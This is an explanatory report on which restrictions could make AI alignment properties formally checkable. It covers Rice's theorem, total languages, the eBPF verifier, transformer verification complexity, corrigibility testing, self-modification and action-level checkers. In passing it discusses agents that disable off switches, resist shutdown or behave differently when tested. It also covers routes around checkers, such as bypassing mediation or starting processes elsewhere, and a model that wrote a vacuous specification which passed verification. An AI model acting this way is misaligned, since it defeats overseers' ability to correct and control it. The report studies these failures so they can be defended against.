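# Restrictions on AI systems that could make alignment properties checkable

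## Why arbitrary programs cannot be checked and restricted ones can

Verifying a system means showing, by proof or exhaustive check, that it has a stated property in every case covered. The precise statement of that property is called the specification. In testing, by contrast, an engineer tries only a sample of cases and hopes the rest behave the same way. Engineers have verified operating-system kernels and train-scheduling software.

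AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their overseers intend. This report calls a property alignment-relevant if it bears on whether a system does so. Some of these properties seem possible to verify, such as that an agent sends no secret data or does not resist shutdown. A theorem from the 1950s rules out a checker that works for every possible program, though people often cite it as showing that nobody can ever verify such a property. Software engineers rarely need a checker that general. Instead, they adopt restrictions, which are limits on how they build a system, or on what it may do, that make a property easier to check.

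### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to find a single algorithm that takes any program and any input and always determines correctly, in finite time, whether the program would finish on that input or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists. Suppose one did, and call it *H*. We can then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program would halt when given its own text. *D* then does the opposite, looping forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stopping if *H* outputs "runs forever". If we run *D* on its own text, *H*'s output about *D* is wrong in either case, so *H* cannot exist. A question is decidable if some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, so halting is undecidable.

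In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from halting to almost every property of what a program computes. Every program computes a function from inputs to outputs, which is undefined for any input on which the program never finishes. A property of such functions is non-trivial if some programs compute a function that has it and others do not. Rice's theorem states that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program's function has it.

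The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives, turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. Suppose the function that is undefined everywhere, which a program computes by looping forever on every input, lacks the property (if it has the property, swap "has" and "lacks" below). Let *q* be a program whose function has the property. To find out whether a program *M* halts on an input *w*, we build a new program that takes an input *y*, first runs *M* on *w*, and then computes *q*(*y*). If *M* halts on *w*, the new program behaves exactly like *q* and has the property. If *M* never halts on *w*, the new program never outputs anything and lacks the property. Checking whether the new program has the property would therefore show whether *M* halts on *w*.

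The theorem applies to what a program computes, not to its text or running time. An algorithm can easily decide whether a program contains an "if" statement, or whether it halts within five steps, which only requires running it for five steps. The function from inputs to outputs also leaves out an AI agent's actions along the way, such as deleting a file before it returns an answer. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends the impossibility to observable behaviour, including these operations. Someone who runs a program will eventually see a deletion if there is one, but if there is none, they may wait forever without learning so.

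### What the word "arbitrary" leaves open

None of this prevents a proof about a particular program. Consider this loop, in which *x* and *y* start as whole numbers and a user keeps typing:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if the user types 1:
        x = x - 1
        y = y + 1
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

The loop must stop whatever the user types, even though *y* may go up as well as down, because the quantity 2*x* + *y* falls by exactly one on every pass and stays positive as long as the loop runs. The upper branch subtracts two from this quantity and adds one, while the lower branch subtracts one. Starting from *x* = 5 and *y* = 5, the loop cannot make more than 15 passes. Turing described this method of proof in 1949. Rice's theorem implies only that no algorithm can both find a suitable quantity for every program that has one and recognise every program that has none.

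It is also possible to prove things about whole classes of programs. A Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, is a table of rules for reading, writing and moving along an endless tape. The number of states measures the size of the table. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) determined whether each machine with five states and two symbols halts when started on a blank tape. After removing redundant cases, they had 181,385,789 machines to decide. The proof assistant Coq, software that checks formal proofs step by step, checked the whole argument. Among the machines that halt, the longest run takes 47,176,870 steps. Many of the machines that never halt fall into a repeating pattern, which a program can detect by running them. For nearly all of the others that never halt, the team enclosed every configuration the machine could reach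 in a larger, simpler set, then showed that no step leads out of the set and that no configuration in it halts. None of the general methods worked for thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs.

On 30 October 2026, bbchallenge's wiki page *BB(6)* still listed 608 undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once. One of them, Antihydra, halts only if a number sequence resembling the one in the notoriously hard Collatz conjecture ever produces more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, 25 states are enough for a machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers is false. There is also a 748-state machine that halts if and only if the standard axioms of set theory contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but this cannot be proved from them.

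Limiting the size of programs is a poor restriction by itself. Any finite list of programs is technically decidable, because a table of the right answers exists, but someone still has to find that table. Engineers want a tractable question, one they can answer with realistic time and memory, so they restrict how programs are written to make the proof easy to find.

### How software engineers work around the theorem

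One way around undecidability is to accept a checker that errs in only one direction. A checker is sound if it never approves a program that lacks the property, and complete if it never rejects a program that has it. For almost anything worth checking, no checker can be sound, complete and certain to finish, according to course notes from the University of Washington. Designers of programming languages usually give up completeness.

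Type systems are the everyday case. A type system is a set of rules, applied before a program runs, that reject programs which might misuse data or operations, for instance by dividing a number by a word. The Washington notes include a harmless program that fails such a check. In the language ML it reads:

```
fun f g = (g 7, g true)
f (fn x => (x, x))
```

The first line defines *f*, which takes a function *g*, applies it to the number 7 and to the truth value "true", and pairs the results. The second line passes *f* a function that returns a pair of copies of its input. If run, the program would return ((7, 7), (true, true)) without a type error, but ML's type checker rejects it. The rules give *g* a single input type inside *f*, but `g 7` requires that type to be a whole number and `g true` requires it to be a truth value. The checker does not take into account that the only function passed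 to *f* works on both.

A programmer can get the same result by wrapping both values in a common type, though this adds some clutter, and more expressive type systems accept the original. But no improvement removes every such case. Slides from the University of Maryland show why with a loop followed by an illegal write outside an array. The program misbehaves only if the loop finishes, so, as in Rice's proof, a checker that judged all such programs correctly would solve the halting problem.

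The handbook for the programming language Rust, in an edition hosted by Brown University, defends the choice on practical grounds. Rejecting a correct program inconveniences a programmer, but accepting an incorrect one would destroy the trust that makes the guarantee useful. A checker that rejects every program is sound, so the hard part is building a sound checker that also accepts most of the programs people want to write.

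Engineers can also restrict the language so that the hard cases cannot be expressed. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposed a discipline in which every computation terminates. Such languages are called total languages. The usual rule lets a function call itself only on a strictly smaller part of its input. For example, a function that sums a list may call itself on the list minus its first item, and since lists are finite, the calls eventually stop. For processes that should run indefinitely, Turner separates finite data from codata, which may be infinite.

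A total language, one in which every program halts, cannot express an interpreter for itself, meaning a program *E* that takes the text of any program in the language and an input and returns what that program would return. If it could, it could also express the program *D*(*x*) = *E*(*x*, *x*) + 1. Given its own text, *D* would have to return one more than it returns, which is impossible. Even when every program halts, running one shows only what it does on a particular input. Establishing what it does on infinitely many inputs still requires a proof, and no general procedure finds one.

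A restricted language is already widely used inside Linux. A faulty program in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices, can crash the whole machine. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) describes eBPF, which lets users load their own programs into the kernel if each program first passes a verifier. According to eBPF Docs' *Verifier*, the verifier walks through the program and tracks the range of values each register (a small storage slot in the processor) could hold. If a register holds something between 10 and 30 and the program branches on whether it exceeds 20, the verifier follows one branch with the range 10 to 20 and the other with 21 to 30. It rejects any program in which some branch might read memory out of bounds, and any program too complex to finish checking within one million inspected instructions.

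The verifier's treatment of loops shows how checking can rule out harmless programs. Before version 5.3 of the kernel, the verifier rejected every loop. It now accepts a loop if it can establish that the loop ends, which it does by checking every pass. eBPF Docs' *Loops in BPF* gives the example of a loop that scans the body of a network packet. The packet's length is stored as a 16-bit number, so the verifier must allow for up to 65,535 passes. With 20 instructions in the loop body, that comes to more than 1.3 million instructions, and the verifier rejects the loop even though it is harmless and would always end. Capping the scan at the first 100 bytes, which is usually enough, solves the problem. Kernel developers later added a loop function that always ends, after at most about eight million passes, so the verifier doesn't have to check each pass of loops that use it. Loops still cause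 problems, as Zingerman (2025) told a conference of Linux developers in *Loops handling by BPF verifier and what should we do about it?*

The eBPF verifier also depends on a narrow specification, the remaining way around the theorem. It checks that a program terminates, stays within its permitted memory, avoids deadlock and reads nothing uninitialised, but not that a packet filter blocks the right packets. Type systems also have narrow specifications. In an example from the Washington notes, a function meant to compute powers adds where it should multiply, but it passes ML's type checker because adding two numbers is not a type error. A narrow specification leaves most of what people care about unproved, but the proof needs to track only a few facts, such as ranges and types, through the program.

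### The dispute over containing superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) brought Rice's theorem into the public debate about AI with *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They imagine a function Harm(*R*, *D*) that decides whether a program *R*, given the state of the world *D* as input, will harm humans, and a controller that lets *R* run exactly when it will not harm them. Then they define a program that executes an arbitrary Turing machine on an arbitrary input and then calls HarmHumans(). This program does harm if and only if the Turing machine halts. A working Harm function would therefore solve the halting problem, so none exists.

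To extend its argument to superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, the paper must also assume that such a system could run any program. It acknowledges that restricted programs can be verified but dismisses that approach for superintelligence, arguing that machines that help with epidemics, poverty and climate change will unavoidably use unrestricted programming languages and take the state of the world as input. A Max Planck Society press release on the paper gave the public the strong reading in its title, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

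In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which accepts the mathematics but objects to applying a result about arbitrary programs to the programs people build. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but particular statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved. Similarly, engineers can write code designed to be verified, and they could design even a very capable AI not to execute arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER concedes that such systems may still be too complex to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

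The reply is right about what the theorem implies. It could also have noted that the paper defines containment as stopping harmful runs *and allowing all others*, which requires completeness as well as soundness. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that deciding whether a machine is harmful will involve, at best, a small but positive error rate, but a sound controller's errors could all be harmless runs that it blocked. Their assumption is harder to dismiss, because AI agents now routinely write and run code in general-purpose languages, and much of their usefulness comes from doing so. Whether a system would still be worth having without that freedom depends on engineering and cost, not on computability theory. One of the paper's illustrations is also out of date. It cited about 40 five-state Turing machines whose behaviour nobody could settle, and the proof described above has since settled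 them all.

*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes teaching students the recurring argument that Rice's theorem makes total guarantees of "aligned" AI behaviour impossible. That limit applies to a tool that must judge any program it receives, but not necessarily to a developer verifying one system designed to be verified. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) draw a more useful lesson in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary model but decidable for models built from parts that always halt.

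### Six kinds of alignment-relevant property

The containment proof oversimplifies harm by treating it as a single named operation, HarmHumans(), which a checker could at least search for. Real systems have no such operation, and the properties their overseers care about differ greatly in how hard they are to specify and to prove. It helps to separate six kinds of property, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, though a hard case of an earlier kind can be harder than an easy case of a later one.

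1. Which actions the system takes. An example is that an agent never sends a file from a private folder to an outside address. Actions pass through an interface that engineers control, so a small program can inspect each one before it takes effect, whatever goes on inside the model.

2. Whether an output is correct. A piece of code sorts every list, or a mathematical proof contains no false step. The check examines the product and can ignore how the system arrived at it, but somebody has to define "correct", which is easy for sorting and very hard for legal advice.

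3. What function a network computes. A neural network is a large arrangement of numerical weights that training has set. The property might be that no small change to a photograph of a stop sign alters the network's answer. A proof must now cover every input in some range, including inputs that nobody has ever tried.

4. How the system reasons. A lender may want to know that a model makes no use of an applicant's ethnicity, even indirectly. Two networks can compute the same function by different routes, so a proof about the function leaves this open. The specification has to refer to internal parts of the network, and someone must first establish what those parts represent.

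5. What effects the system has on the world. That a dosing plan will not injure a patient depends on the patient as well as the program. A proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of how actions change the environment, and it fails wherever the description is wrong.

6. What the system aims at. Overseers would like to know that an AI does not resist shutdown, and that it behaves well for reasons that will still hold when it has more power or less supervision. Such a property ranges over situations that nobody has listed, and researchers have no agreed way to write "aims at" as a formal statement about a program.

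## Limiting computation: guaranteed halting, finite precision, short horizons and frozen systems

Rice's theorem relies on programs that might run forever, so one response is to build AI systems that always halt. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI only from components that halt. The method starts from a finite set of models and operations that have a desired property and combines them only in ways that preserve it, so every resulting system also has the property. Other researchers limit the precision of a network's arithmetic, the length of its inputs, the number of steps a verifier inspects or the system's freedom to change itself. Such limits can make an undecidable question decidable, though computing the answer would often still take impractically long.

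### Components that halt and outputs that pass a judge

Most neural networks already halt. A feed-forward network passes numbers through a fixed series of layers, so it does the same amount of arithmetic on every input. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, also halts if the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance.

Melo and colleagues assume that someone has written a judge, a function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. They call the system aligned if the judge returns true for every input. If inputs are *L* bits long, a verifier can run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and apply the judge to each result. This procedure always ends with the right answer, but it is practical only for tiny inputs. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, so there are about 10²³⁶ possible images. The paper also mentions that many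 networks behave linearly within each of a large number of regions, so a verifier can check regions instead of individual inputs. However, the number of regions can also grow very quickly with the size of the network.

Their more practical proposal is to leave the network unverified and filter its output. The judge checks every output when the system is used, and if it rejects one, the system returns a fallback that the judge accepts. Suppose a network outputs a number meant to be the probability that a picture shows a cat. Its training doesn't prevent it from returning 1.3. A final step that replaces anything above 1 with 1, and anything below 0 with 0, guarantees the right range on every input, whatever the weights are.

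The filter takes extra computing time, and the fallback may be less useful than the output it replaces. A chatbot can fall back on declining to answer, but an always acceptable fallback may be hard to find for other systems, such as a car on a motorway, which cannot simply stop. The main difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. Clipping a confidence score to the range from 0 to 1 does not make it accurate. If the judge for "harmless medical advice" is itself a trained network, the proof establishes only that every output passes that network, which may classify harmful advice as harmless.

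If one halting program passes its result to another, the combined program also halts. But many other properties are not preserved when components are combined. For example, one component might read a private file and return the text, while another posts any text it receives on a public web page. Both have legitimate uses, but together they publish the private file. For each property, the method therefore needs a separate proof that the permitted ways of combining components preserve it.

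Agents break the guarantee in another way. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and normally stops when it produces a special end marker. It might never produce one, so developers cap the number of tokens. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Melo and colleagues point out that this loop can run forever even though every call to the model ends. A judge written for single outputs also gives no guarantee about a whole sequence of actions. For example, a judge that approves any payment below $1,000 will approve a hundred payments of $900, which total $90,000.

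Their fix is a counter that covers the entire run. After a set number of steps, it forces the system into a small group of final states that it can never leave. They suggest about 32 (2⁵) such states, few enough for human specialists to examine each one. They give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable limit on running time, but at a billion steps per second that would take about 38 million years, so a useful limit would have to be much lower. It would also have to cover any process the agent starts, since stopping the agent does not stop a program it has started on another machine.

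### Why halting is not enough

In the 2024 version of their paper, Melo and colleagues write that making halting decidable also makes a system's other properties decidable, including alignment. This is true only if the inputs are bounded too. Take any Turing machine *M* and consider this program, which accepts any whole number *n*:

```
def P(n):
    run M for n steps
    if M has halted:
        return 0
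    else:
        return 1
```

Suppose a program *P* takes a number *n*, runs another program *M* for at most *n* steps, and outputs 0 only if *M* halts within them. *P* halts on every input, but it outputs 0 for some *n* if and only if *M* eventually halts. An algorithm that could decide whether any given always-halting program ever outputs 0 would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. If 0 stands for "delete the backups", no general method can rule it out, even though every run ends. If *n* has a maximum, a verifier can try all the cases.

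A real computer has finite memory, so the halting problem is decidable for it in principle. A machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2ᵐ states, and if it repeats a state without receiving new input, it is in a loop. Melo and colleagues accept this, but argue that checking for such loops has no practical use, because the computer doing the checking would have to be far larger than the one it checked, and checking that larger computer would require a larger one still.

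Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* raises a different objection to the halting proposal. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every logical sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures. The paper concludes that a verifier can exhaustively check any one finite system but cannot in general certify a property across all finite hardware configurations. As with *P*, each case is finite but there is no largest case. This matters to someone who wants a single certificate for systems of every size, but a developer who ships a model with fixed memory and a fixed maximum input needs a certificate only for that model.

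### How hard it is to check a transformer

Today's language models are transformers, networks that process sequences of tokens using a mechanism called attention. In an attention layer, each position in the sequence scores other positions and takes in more information from those with higher scores. A transformer encoder reads an entire input, returns one result instead of generating text, and always halts. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a given encoder accepts at least one input, meaning that it returns 1 for that input.

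Many verification problems include the question of whether an encoder accepts any input of a given kind. Suppose an encoder screens messages and should accept only those in which a value follows every key. To check that it does, a verifier has to find out whether the encoder accepts any message that breaks this rule.

The question is undecidable for idealised encoders, with numbers of any size and inputs of any length. The proof uses a puzzle in which square tiles must match their neighbours. Such tilings can encode the run of a Turing machine, with each row of tiles recording the machine's state one step after the previous row. The encoder only has to check that the tiles listed in its input fit together, without running the machine itself. Since the input can be any length, it can record a computation of any length. This is the same trick as in *P*. The question remains undecidable even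 if the number of bits the encoder uses grows only logarithmically with the input's length.

Tighter limits make the question decidable, and computer scientists then ask how much time or memory the worst cases need as the problem grows. The results below use four terms.

- A problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, there is evidence for it that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the evidence can be much harder. All known algorithms for the hardest problems in NP take more than polynomial time in the worst case.
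- NEXPTIME, also written NEXP, is defined in the same way, except that checking the evidence may take exponential time. Its hardest problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory. The time needed may be doubly exponential, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.
- A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and "complete" for the class if it also belongs to it. This use of "complete" has nothing to do with complete checkers.

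*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified transformer design called unique hard attention, in which each position takes information from exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. If several positions tie, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost. The table shows how hard it is to determine whether any input makes the transformer accept.

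| Transformer | Permitted inputs | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised encoder | Any length | Undecidable | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Unique hard attention | Any length | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Unique hard attention that looks only backwards and picks the earliest of tied positions | Any length | In NEXPTIME | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Fixed number of bits per value, any way of encoding positions | Any length | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer and colleagues |
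| Fixed number of bits per value, repeating position codes | Any length | In NEXPTIME | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Idealised encoder | Up to a maximum length written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |
| Idealised encoder | Up to a maximum length, with difficulty measured against that length | NP-complete | Sälzer and colleagues |

The rows describe different mathematical models, so tightening a real transformer's limits does not simply move it down the table. Fixing the number of bits helps because a layer can then produce only finitely many values, which limits how finely attention can distinguish positions in a long input. According to Sälzer and colleagues, this has a similar effect to limiting the length of the input. But Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2026 result that verification is undecidable for transformers with softmax attention, the kind language models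 use, if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

The last two rows differ only in how they measure the size of the problem. If the maximum input length is written in binary, thirty digits are enough to allow a billion tokens, so an input can be far longer than the problem's description. If size is instead counted in tokens, a violating input is never longer than the problem, and running the transformer on it once confirms the violation. Finding such an input may still require searching an enormous number of possibilities.

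The EXPSPACE result shows how a small transformer can conceal a violation. Bergsträßer and colleagues give the example of a transformer that accepts only inputs containing a complete four-digit binary count:

```
0000a#0001b#0010c# ... #1111b#
```

At each `#`, the transformer attends to the previous `#` and checks that the number has gone up by one and that neighbouring letters form permitted pairs. A few such rules ensure that any accepted input contains all 16 numbers, or all 2ᴺ numbers when each has *N* digits. By stacking such counts into the rows of a tiling, the paper constructs transformers whose size grows only polynomially with *n*, but whose shortest accepted input has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols. For *n* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ symbols. If acceptance stands for a violation, the transformer fails its specification, but only on inputs too long for anyone to type.

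A cap on input length rules out these cases, because the system could never receive such an input. This is one reason language models with a fixed context window, the maximum amount of text they can take in at once, are easier to reason about than idealised ones. Bergsträßer and colleagues also suggest looking for kinds of transformer that cannot represent such large counters. Their construction needs attention to find the most recent match. If every layer attends only to earlier positions and picks the earliest match instead, the difficulty falls to NEXPTIME, as the table shows.

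These are worst-case results. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses several of them to argue against general guarantees of alignment, but accepts that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. Engineers have verified useful properties of feed-forward networks even though doing so is an NP-complete problem, as a later section describes. They have made much less progress with transformers. Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as largely out of reach of current verification tools, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists only a few works on verifying them.

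### Checking only the first few steps

An agent that runs indefinitely can misbehave at any time, so a verifier might check only a limited number of steps. Nayebi (2025) takes this approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. Nayebi designs a corrigible agent, one that accepts correction and shutdown by its overseers, then considers what a verifier could establish if an attacker had altered it in unknown ways.

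Proposition 4 of the paper states that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility. The proof reuses the construction of Alfonseca and colleagues, with a corrigibility violation as the harm. Nayebi concludes that practical oversight must restrict the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict the class of agents, and instead limits the number of steps the verifier inspects.

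Proposition 5 describes what the paper calls a "decidable island". An agent counts as safe if the probability that it violates corrigibility within *H* steps is exactly zero. According to the paper, a verifier can decide this in randomised polynomial time, meaning quickly and with a small chance of error. In the proof, the verifier simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and averages the noisy results. It declares the agent safe if the estimated failure rate is below 1/4.

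The test does not match the definition, under which an agent that violates corrigibility in one run out of ten is unsafe. With enough runs, the verifier will almost certainly approve that agent. The proof's error bound is also too loose for its threshold, because it guarantees only that the estimate lies within 1/2 of the true failure rate, so a perfectly safe agent could score above 1/4. More runs would fix this second problem, but no practical number of runs can separate a failure rate of zero from every rate slightly above zero.

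Deciding whether an agent's failure probability is exactly zero can be hard even over a short horizon. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to set each of the *n* true-or-false variables in a logical formula, evaluates the formula, and disables its own off switch if the result is true. Its failure probability is the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible assignments that make the formula true, which is zero exactly when no assignment does. Deciding whether a formula has no such assignment is complete for coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" answer has evidence that is quick to check. Here, that evidence is an assignment that makes the formula true.

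Deciding whether an agent's failure probability is exactly zero is therefore coNP-hard, even over a short horizon. If Nayebi's test answered that question, it would lead to fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, and few complexity theorists believe such algorithms exist. Sampling cannot feasibly find the failures in hard cases. If the formula has 100 variables and only one assignment makes it true, the agent fails about once in 10³⁰ runs.

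In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) finds the same level of difficulty with a similar construction, which turns a formula into a policy that is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is true under every assignment. The result still holds if the specification tolerates a small error rate, provided this is lower than the smallest non-zero error rate the policy could have. Yao also concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible, but the complexity result does not support this, because some policies are easy to verify and a policy can be safe even if nobody can prove it.

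Nayebi's procedure can put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate. If an agent fails in 0.1% of runs, the probability that 3,000 independent runs are all free of failures is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly 0.1%. In general, *n* runs without a failure give a limit of about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

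Whether that is good enough depends on how often people use the agent. At a failure rate of 0.1%, an agent that runs a million times a day would fail about a thousand times a day. Yao considers a much stricter standard of one failure in a billion decisions, and calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions per second would still fail about once every 11.6 days. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is that low would take about three billion test runs without a failure. The calculation assumes that the test runs resemble real use, so it doesn't cover an agent that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently.

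This is testing rather than verification, and it covers only the first *H* steps. An agent that misbehaves only from step *H* + 1 onward will pass every time. The counter that Melo and colleagues propose would prevent this by making the agent stop after step *H*. For an exact guarantee, the verifier would still need to account for every possible course of events. If the environment can respond in ten ways at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of responses after 20 steps. Exhaustive checks are realistic only in small, simple environments. Elsewhere, a verifier needs a proof that covers many sequences at once.

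### Whether the verifier can read the system

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) presents these difficulties as a trilemma. No verifier of alignment over an open-ended range of inputs can be sound, complete and tractable (finishing in polynomial time), though any two of these are possible together. For example, a verifier that approves every system is complete and tractable but not sound.

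The computational half of the argument uses known results that verification is NP-hard for common feed-forward networks and undecidable for architectures that can simulate any program. Agarwal notes that language models with limited context and finite precision are not among those architectures. The statistical half is supposed to hold even without any computational obstacles. A fast verifier can try only a limited number of inputs, and for any such set, an aligned system and a misaligned one could respond identically to every input. The verifier must then give both the same verdict, so it either approves the misaligned system or rejects the aligned one.

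This reasoning assumes that the verifier can only send inputs and look at the outputs. But the paper defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, so it could read the system's parameters. In the paper's example, a system with parameter *θ* takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is greater than *θ*, and 0 otherwise. The paper counts the system as aligned if *θ* is at most 0.05. It argues that a verifier cannot tell a system with *θ* = 0.04 from one with *θ* = 0.06 unless it tries an input between those two values. But a verifier that reads *θ* can compare it with 0.05, which makes the verifier sound, complete and about as fast as a verifier could be.

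Even without access to *θ*, a verifier that knows the specification could try the input 0.05, on which the two systems give different outputs. Agarwal proves that a verifier with *n* queries will wrongly reject aligned systems across at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) of the range of *θ*, or 5% with nine queries. In the proof, Agarwal sets the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems after the verifier has chosen its queries.

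The two halves are therefore less independent than the paper claims. If every problem in NP turned out to be easy, a verifier with access to the weights could quickly check the kinds of network property that are NP-hard to check, without trying every input. The statistical half does apply to a regulator or customer who can only send prompts to a company's model, because a finite set of good responses doesn't rule out bad behaviour on other prompts. Access to the weights could help them significantly.

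Agarwal also reports training a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. Agarwal then applied interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network to obtain a guaranteed lower limit on its output. The method certified areas covering up to 49% of the square but failed at 64%. For the full square, its lower limit was only 0.0002.

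This result mainly shows that the method gives loose bounds, although the paper presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each hidden unit changes its behaviour along a single line, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear within each piece, so its lowest output there occurs at a corner. A computer could quickly check all the corners and give an exact answer. The property might well fail, since the network got only 95% of test points right.

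The trilemma also applies only to classes of systems that are expressive enough. It does not apply to systems with the single parameter *θ*, or to many other restricted systems. Each kind of system needs a separate analysis to determine whether any useful system of that kind is simple enough to be exempt.

### Whether certified systems must stop changing

The results so far concern systems that don't change. In June 2026, Gumbau Mezquita argued that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its next version. His central theorem is that, for certain rules and safety properties, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version will keep its status as safe or unsafe. The rule must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and it must depend only on what the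 program computes, not on how its code is written. Keeping the same status is then a non-trivial property of what a program computes, so Rice's theorem applies.

The paper concludes from this that even if we know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe. This does not follow, and one of the paper's examples contradicts it. In the example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the modification rule makes it answer only the input 0. The rule meets the theorem's conditions, but the next version is never safe, so an algorithm can correctly answer "unsafe" every time.

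The conclusion is correct for other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and the next version responds to each input *y* as the current one responds to *y* + 1. The next version is then safe if and only if the current one outputs 1 on input 1. Knowing that the current version is safe doesn't help us determine whether it does, and no algorithm can determine this for every program.

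Some rules also let a system keep changing forever and remain certified. The earlier network, whose last step clips its output to the range from 0 to 1, is an example. If modifications can change any of its weights but not the clipping step, one short proof covers all future versions. The theorem does not apply, because modifications under this rule never turn a safe system into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that engineers can contain a system by restricting how it modifies itself, but regards this as giving up generality. His argument is sound as a warning about unrestricted self-modification. The remaining dispute is about how much a system loses if part of it must stay fixed.

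Developers could also keep the old version running while they check each new one, and install the new version only if it passes. This would address the paper's objection that a new certificate comes too late because the changed system is already acting while the verifier examines it. If the checker is sound but not complete, it will reject some good updates, so the system will improve more slowly. The checker and the software that installs updates would also have to be beyond the system's control.

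An agent can keep changing after its model's weights are frozen, because many agents write notes that they read later, and developers can add new tools without retraining the model. A proof that covers every input up to the maximum length also covers every possible note, because the notes reach the model as part of its input. But a new tool changes what the agent's outputs do, so a proof about the agent's effects has to be redone unless it already allowed for that tool.

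## Limiting the actions an agent can take

An agent's model chooses actions and other software carries them out, so engineers can put a checker between the two. The checker compares each proposed action with a set of rules, called a policy, and allows only those that comply. It doesn't have to predict what the model will do, so Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this approach.

### Why the checker can ignore the model

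In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. They use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The proof represents the AI as a procedure with no code inside, so Dafny has to allow for it returning any action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside one folder, call only approved tools, and run for at most a fixed number of steps.

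Dafny checks that the system complies with the policy at the start. It then checks that if the system complies at one step, it still complies at the next, whichever action the AI returns. By induction, every sequence of actions complies. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, training or goals, so the guarantee would hold even if an attacker controlled the model.

One of the guarantee's three conditions is complete mediation, which means every action with an outside effect passes through the checker. Moon and Varshney assume this without proving it. If the agent can also reach the network directly or exploit a fault in the operating system, the proof does not cover actions taken that way. They therefore recommend running the whole agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

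The checker must also be correct. The proof covers most of it, but the guarantee still depends on Dafny itself and the code that converts the model's text into an action.

Finally, the policy must capture the harm that people want to prevent. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal specifications, and in one experiment the specification template had no field for what the agent actually did. A model that could read the agent's code left the closest field empty. The rule covered everything recorded in that field, so it was automatically true when nothing was recorded there. The proof passed Dafny and three extra checks that Moon and Varshney had designed to catch poor specifications.

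### Shields that look ahead

An action that breaks no rule may still leave the agent with no safe way to continue. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) addresses this problem for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. The paper proposes a shield, a checker that removes any action from which a violation could become unavoidable. An algorithm computes the shield from a finite model of the environment and a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time.

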